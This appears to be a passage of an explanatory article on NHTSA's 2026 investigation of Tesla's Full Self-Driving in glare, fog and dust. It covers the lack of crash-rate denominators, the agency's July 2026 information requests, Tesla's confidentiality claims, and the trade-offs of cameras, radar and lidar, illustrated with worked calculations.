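Nearly every case that reaches the agency comes from the bottom right cell. If drivers took over safely after a timely warning in a thousand other encounters, none of those encounters would appear in the file. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often FSD misses a vehicle in glare, or what share of those misses the warning system catches. Engineers need both figures to decide whether a better camera or a better warning would prevent more crashes.

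The detector and the software that judges visibility may also fail for the same reason. If that software uses the camera's own images, both can misclassify a smooth grey patch of fog as empty road. Research monitors of image quality detect many kinds of degradation on average but are much less accurate at predicting failures on single images.

A third failure involves the driver. In 2024, NHTSA suggested that drivers might not realise they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain, which means deciding whether the light and weather were suitable for FSD. This is hard for drivers to judge when they can see better than the camera. A person with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the car ahead clearly and have no reason to suspect that FSD has not detected it.

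### A count without a denominator

The risk cannbe calculated from nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust. If they drove a billion miles with FSD in total and 1% of that was in such conditions, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles. If the share was 5%, it would be 0.18. Even the correct rate would mean little without the rate for human drivers on the same roads in the same conditions, since people also crash in fog.

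In its letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024 for each vehicle model and driving mode. It didn't ask for mileage by visibility, so even a full answer would lack the denominator needed to calculate crash rates in poor visibility.

The agency's definition of poor visibility makes such a division difficult. It covers circumstances the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources, that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A drive into low sun in which FSD recognised everything would not count as reduced visibility. The definition works for sorting crashes, but it excludes most safe drives in these conditions, so a crash rate based on it would be far too high. A usable rate needs a definition that does not depend on how the system performed, such as visibility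 in metres or the angle between the sun and the camera.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA (2025) found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla said the delays were caused by a data collection problem that it had fixed.

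The rules for counting crashes also changed. The 2024 letter included a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, while the 2026 letter uses 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver took control 20 seconds before impact would therefore count only under the 2024 rule. But the 2026 letter also includes crashes in which the poor visibility was recognised only in a later assessment. The two totals may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

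Newer crash reports add little evidence. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deaths in crashes where a Tesla system was reportedly in use. Redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records, and these crashes can't be added to the nine without evidence of glare, fog or dust.

Case reports can still establish some things that a crash rate can't. A single well-recorded crash can prove that a failure is possible in a car on sale, with its real cameras and software. A time-stamped recording can also show when the glare began, when FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, when the alert came and when the driver reacted. NHTSA based its finding about late warnings on this kind of evidence, so the finding does not depend on how many miles other cars drove safely.

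### The questions of July 2026

The July letter contains 24 requests. Several would supply exactly the measurements that the crash reports lack.

The inquiry mostly excludes darkness. A footnote to its definition of reduced visibility explains that headlights may overcome ordinary darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. It adds that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, so the inquiry covers glare only when that adjustment is not enough. The nine crashes are therefore evidence about glare and airborne particles, and provide little evidence about noise or motion blur at night. Excluding darkness is optimistic, because IIHS found that some cars with their low beams on failed to slow for a pedestrian in dark clothes.

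Request 8 asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each. These figures would translate directly into a safe speed. If the system warns the driver as soon as an obstacle comes within its detection distance, the car can stop in time when

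detection distance ≥ speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

With the same reaction time and braking as before, the highest safe speeds are:

| Detection distance | Highest speed for a stationary obstacle |
|---|---|
| 120 m | 115 km/h |
| 60 m | 73 km/h |
| 30 m | 45 km/h |

If fog cuts the detection distance from 120 m to 30 m, a car that stays at 115 km/h is travelling at more than twice the safe speed. A manufacturer that knew these distances could make the car slow down instead of relying on the driver to notice an alert.

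In Request 7, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. If a warning came late, slow recognition would point to the software that judges visibility, and slow alerting to the rule for issuing alerts. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

Request 15 resembles the audits of training data described earlier. It concerns two versions of the warning software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks for the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test sets, and for ten random samples of every condition that triggers the software. The request covers only the data behind the warnings, so a complete answer could show that Tesla had plenty of glare images for recognising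 glare without showing how many it had used to train FSD to detect a vehicle in front of the sun.

The agency also asks how often the warning software was right and wrong, which matters because false alarms are hard to avoid when poor visibility is rare. Suppose the cameras are impaired in 1% of driving minutes, and the software detects 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 5% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only 15% of the alarms are correct, so drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Reducing false alarms to 0.5% of clear minutes would raise the share of correct alarms to about 65%, but the software would usually miss more impaired minutes as a result.

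That trade-off may explain why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Request 14 is for Tesla's reasons and any study of whether drivers still notice the alert. Request 16 covers what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up in return. The quieter alert could be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, or it could have further weakened an already weak safeguard. Without the error counts, neither possibility can be ruled out.

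NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when fog appears.

### "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's answer

In Request 4, NHTSA asks for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do.

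The document is not public. Electrek, an electric-car news site, infers from its title that it almost certainly analyzes situations that radar catches and cameras miss (*NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, 2026). The inference is reasonable, but a title is weak evidence. The document could describe a few memorable incidents or systematically compare thousands, and these would deserve very different weight.

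Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on August 12. A week before, the company asked for more time on eight of them, and the agency extended the deadline for those eight to September 23, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the questions about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. Answers about detection distance, the softened alert and the training data were still due on August 12.

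By early December 2026, no answer from Tesla had appeared in public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

Tesla has responded to NHTSA even where no public answer exists. In the *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that accompanied its first set of answers, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret in perpetuity. It argued that competitors could use the details to improve their own vehicles and investigations, and that others could use them to smear the brand. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of a later answer, so that answer has no public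 version. Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight in March 2026. The agency has evidently looked at more than nine incidents, but outsiders can't check how it chose the nine.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and developed the degradation detection system as part of the change. It also disabled the radar in cars already on the road. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Musk added that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks. That comparison shows that vision can be enough for driving in general, but not that a fixed camera behind a windscreen can cope with a low sun, when a person can squint, move their head or lower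 the visor.

The argument about noise has a sound core. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 m and a poor radar does so with an error of 4 m, and the errors are independent. Averaging the two gives

√(1² + 4²) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.1 m,

which is twice as bad as using the camera alone. If the software gives each sensor a weight in proportion to 1 ÷ error², the combined error is 0.97 m, an improvement of only 3%. In clear weather, then, a poor radar adds little even when the software uses it well, and does harm when the software uses it badly.

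If glare raises the camera's error to 20 m, the best weighting of the camera and the same radar gives a combined error of 3.9 m, but the weights from clear weather give 18.8 m. Adding radar therefore doesn't remove the need for software that detects when the camera has become unreliable, although a strong radar echo from an object the camera doesn't report could itself serve as a warning.

Tesla also argues that it has solved the glare problem in the camera. NHTSA reports that on an April 2025 earnings call the company claimed a breakthrough in "direct photon counting" that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In July 2026 the agency was still asking for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. It also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the feature would have improved detection.

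The name suggests that the network reads the sensor's raw values instead of the processed picture, which could help. If a processor maps 4,096 sensor levels evenly onto 256, differences of fewer than 16 levels can disappear from the picture, but a network that reads the raw values could still use them. A camera may therefore have recorded more detail than is visible in a picture that looks washed out to a person.

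Raw values do not remove glare. The photon noise of the added light remains, and a saturated pixel still records only its maximum value. Tesla could shorten the exposure to avoid saturation, but the camera would then collect fewer photons from the shaded parts of the scene. Counting photons could therefore greatly reduce failures, but "eliminates" overstates its effect. Fog and dust are a separate problem because they block part of the light from the object before it reaches the camera.

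### The case for radar and lidar

Car radar typically works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the waves pass through fog with little scattering, and sunlight does not interfere with the receiver. Radar also measures relative speed directly from the change in frequency of the echo. Both properties could help in situations like the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

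Radar's main weakness is that it measures direction imprecisely. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 cm wide, that is 0.039 radians, or 3.9 m at a distance of 100 m, which is about the width of a lane. The radar may then be unable to distinguish a stopped car from a sign beside the road. If the software acts on stationary echoes, the car brakes for signs, but if it ignores them, it may fail to detect a stopped car. An imaging radar reduces the problem by using more antennas spread over a wider area, which lets it resolve smaller angles.

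In private messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but argued that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied with examples of high-definition radars, and Musk did not answer on that point. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, also repeats reports that Tesla engineers warned against removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether available radars are good enough, and whether their benefit in rare conditions justifies the cost and the extra false alarms.

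Mirza and colleagues found that darkness hardly affects lidar. Lidar also has much finer angular resolution than ordinary radar. But its infrared light typically has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is shorter than the width of a fog droplet, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light. Lidar therefore helps more at night and in glare than in fog, and radar is the better complement in fog or dust. Road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues showed that lidar also has failures.

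Tests of complete cars don't yet show a clear advantage for extra sensors. In the IIHS clothing tests, the camera-based Subaru did better than the Honda, which also has radar. But those tests took place in clear air without a low sun, so they left out the conditions in which radar should help most.

A direct comparison would need similar cars with and without active radar, driven in the same fog and glare. Tesla's 2021 change may have made one possible, since both kinds of car were on the road for a time. Request 5 of the July letter covers any reduced-visibility tests Tesla ran before or after the switch to cameras alone, and any comparisons between versions of the system. Tesla received more time to respond to this request and seven others.
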